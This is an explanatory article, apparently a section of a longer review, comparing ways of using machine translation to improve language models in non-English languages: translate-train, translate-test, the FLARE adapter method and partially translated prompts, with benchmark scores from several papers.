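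The 7B model translates into Thai very badly, so training on its own translations didn't improve its Thai maths score. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 1.9 for Thai, against 37.1 for German. The 70B version reached 12.0 for Thai, and training on its own translations raised its Thai maths score by 19.8 points. The 7B model could also learn to do the problems in Thai from better translations, as its score rose from 8.1 to 28.5 when GPT-3.5 did the translating.

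Ri and colleagues also tried translate-test, in which Llama 2 translated the questions into English and its English-tuned version answered them. In maths this did about as well as training on Llama 2's own translations, scoring 32.2 in German, 32.5 in Russian, 7.2 in Thai and 28.8 in Chinese. On XNLI it did far better, with 87.3 in German and 82.4 in Thai.

Those XNLI scores are suspiciously high. Llama 2 scores 88.2 on the original English sentences, and Llama 3.1 loses 12 points on NLLB's translations of the same test. Perhaps Llama 2 saw the English originals in pretraining and partly reproduced them instead of translating, but the paper doesn't test this.

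### Mixing English into the adapter

FLARE, the method that Borchert and colleagues designed, combines the two kinds of translation. The model trains on translated data, and both in training and in use it also gets an English version of the text. It processes the two versions separately and merges them inside LoRA's small matrices. Ordinary LoRA adds BAx to a layer's output. With t for the layer's state on the Telugu text and s for its state on the English text, FLARE adds

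B × [ReLU(As) + ReLU(At)]

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since A reduces each state to 64 numbers, merging them takes little compute. The English states come from the English-tuned model without the new correction.

The method adds the two texts position by position, so the tenth English token is added to the tenth Telugu token even if they are unrelated. The team hoped that ReLU would filter out some of the mismatch, but with XLM-R a plain sum worked almost as well.

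On TyDiQA-GoldP, Llama scored 42.8 with ordinary translate-train and 47.7 with FLARE, while Gemma scored 49.9 and 52.1. Putting the English and the translated text one after the other in the prompt gave 46.1 for Llama and 51.3 for Gemma, and the difference between this simpler method and FLARE was not significant in the paper's tests. FLARE's clear advantage is that it takes over 40 per cent less time to train. In Telugu, the scores were 46.2 with the simpler method, 40.7 with FLARE and 31.8 without any English.

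The benefit depends on the model having an English version of each question when it answers. XLM-R's performance on NusaX dropped by 30 per cent when it had the English version only during training. A developer therefore has to translate every question into English, as in translate-test, and also train a separate correction for each language.

### Translating part of a prompt

Many developers skip tuning and simply prompt a model. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, treated a prompt as four parts: the instruction, the text to work on, the worked examples and the answer. They tried all 24 combinations of English and the original language, with and without examples, on several models. The table shows F1 for questions about a passage with GPT-3.5, calculated from the best score and the relative gains that the paper reports:

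| Language | Everything in the language | Everything in English | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Arabic | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Bengali | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Telugu | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The last column overstates the method's performance, because the team chose the best of 24 prompts using the same 250 questions it reported scores on. The other two columns don't have this problem. The prompt in the original language beat full translation in all 11 languages except German. The strongest pattern across combinations was that leaving the passage in the original language helped.

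Part of the loss from full translation probably comes from scoring. The team translated English answers back before comparing them with the references. A name usually keeps its spelling when translated from English to German, but in Russian or Bengali its spelling or ending can change, and then it matches no word in the reference.

When the model only had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, full translation instead beat using the original language in 9 of 11 languages. The answer in this task is a fixed word, so translating it back can't introduce errors.

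Translation also helps when the model has to answer from memory. In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested prompted models on six tasks in 24 languages. In the lower-resource group, which includes Arabic, Bengali, Telugu and Korean, Llama 2 70B Chat averaged 36.5 when it had to reason in English about the original question and 54.4 when Google Translate had first put the question into English. The score rose from 7.0 to 50.0 on maths problems, and from 25.7 to 43.1 on MKQA, whose questions come without a passage. With NLLB as the translator, the MKQA score didn't improve (24.7).

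### When to leave the text alone

Most of these tests favour translation, since XNLI, XCOPA and MGSM consist of English material that people translated. Liu and colleagues point out that such tests lack culture-specific content, so they took real requests to ChatGPT in 10 languages and had GPT-4o grade the answers with and without translation. Llama 2 70B did better with translation in every language, while ChatGPT did better with the original text in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish. GPT-4o estimated that between 30 and 74 per cent of the requests needed local knowledge, depending on the language. In one of the paper's examples, the model gets an exam question about a Swahili proverb wrong once the proverb is translated into English.

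Some languages also have no good translator. NLLB doesn't cover Madurese or Ngaju, two languages of Indonesia, so Borchert and colleagues had it translate into Indonesian instead. After training on the result, Llama's score in Ngaju fell from 65.4 to 58.0, although its average over the NusaX languages rose by three points. They dropped a third language, Toba Batak, because its translations led to scores no better than guessing.

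A general-purpose model may not be a good substitute for a dedicated translation model. D K and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B averaged 69.6 on COMET when translating XQuAD's English passages with markers, well below NLLB. In Arabic, Gemma scored 54.3 and NLLB scored 83.4.

Translation can also split or remove the words a task asks for. D K and colleagues show a sentence whose Malayalam translation splits a marked phrase in two, and another whose natural Japanese translation omits a marked pronoun. A translator that tries to keep the marked words intact may write a less natural translation. D K and colleagues expect this to do little harm when the text is used only for training, but Ri and colleagues warn that unnatural translations matter more when the task is to write long answers.

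The evidence from 2025 favours keeping the original text when the answer must be copied word for word from a passage. With newer models, this also holds for tasks where translation used to do better, at least in larger languages. In Haj Ahmed and colleagues' 2026 tests, Qwen3-32B answered at least nine in ten of Belebele's Korean and Japanese questions correctly without tuning or translation, but only about half of the Amharic ones, where a good translator could still make a large difference.
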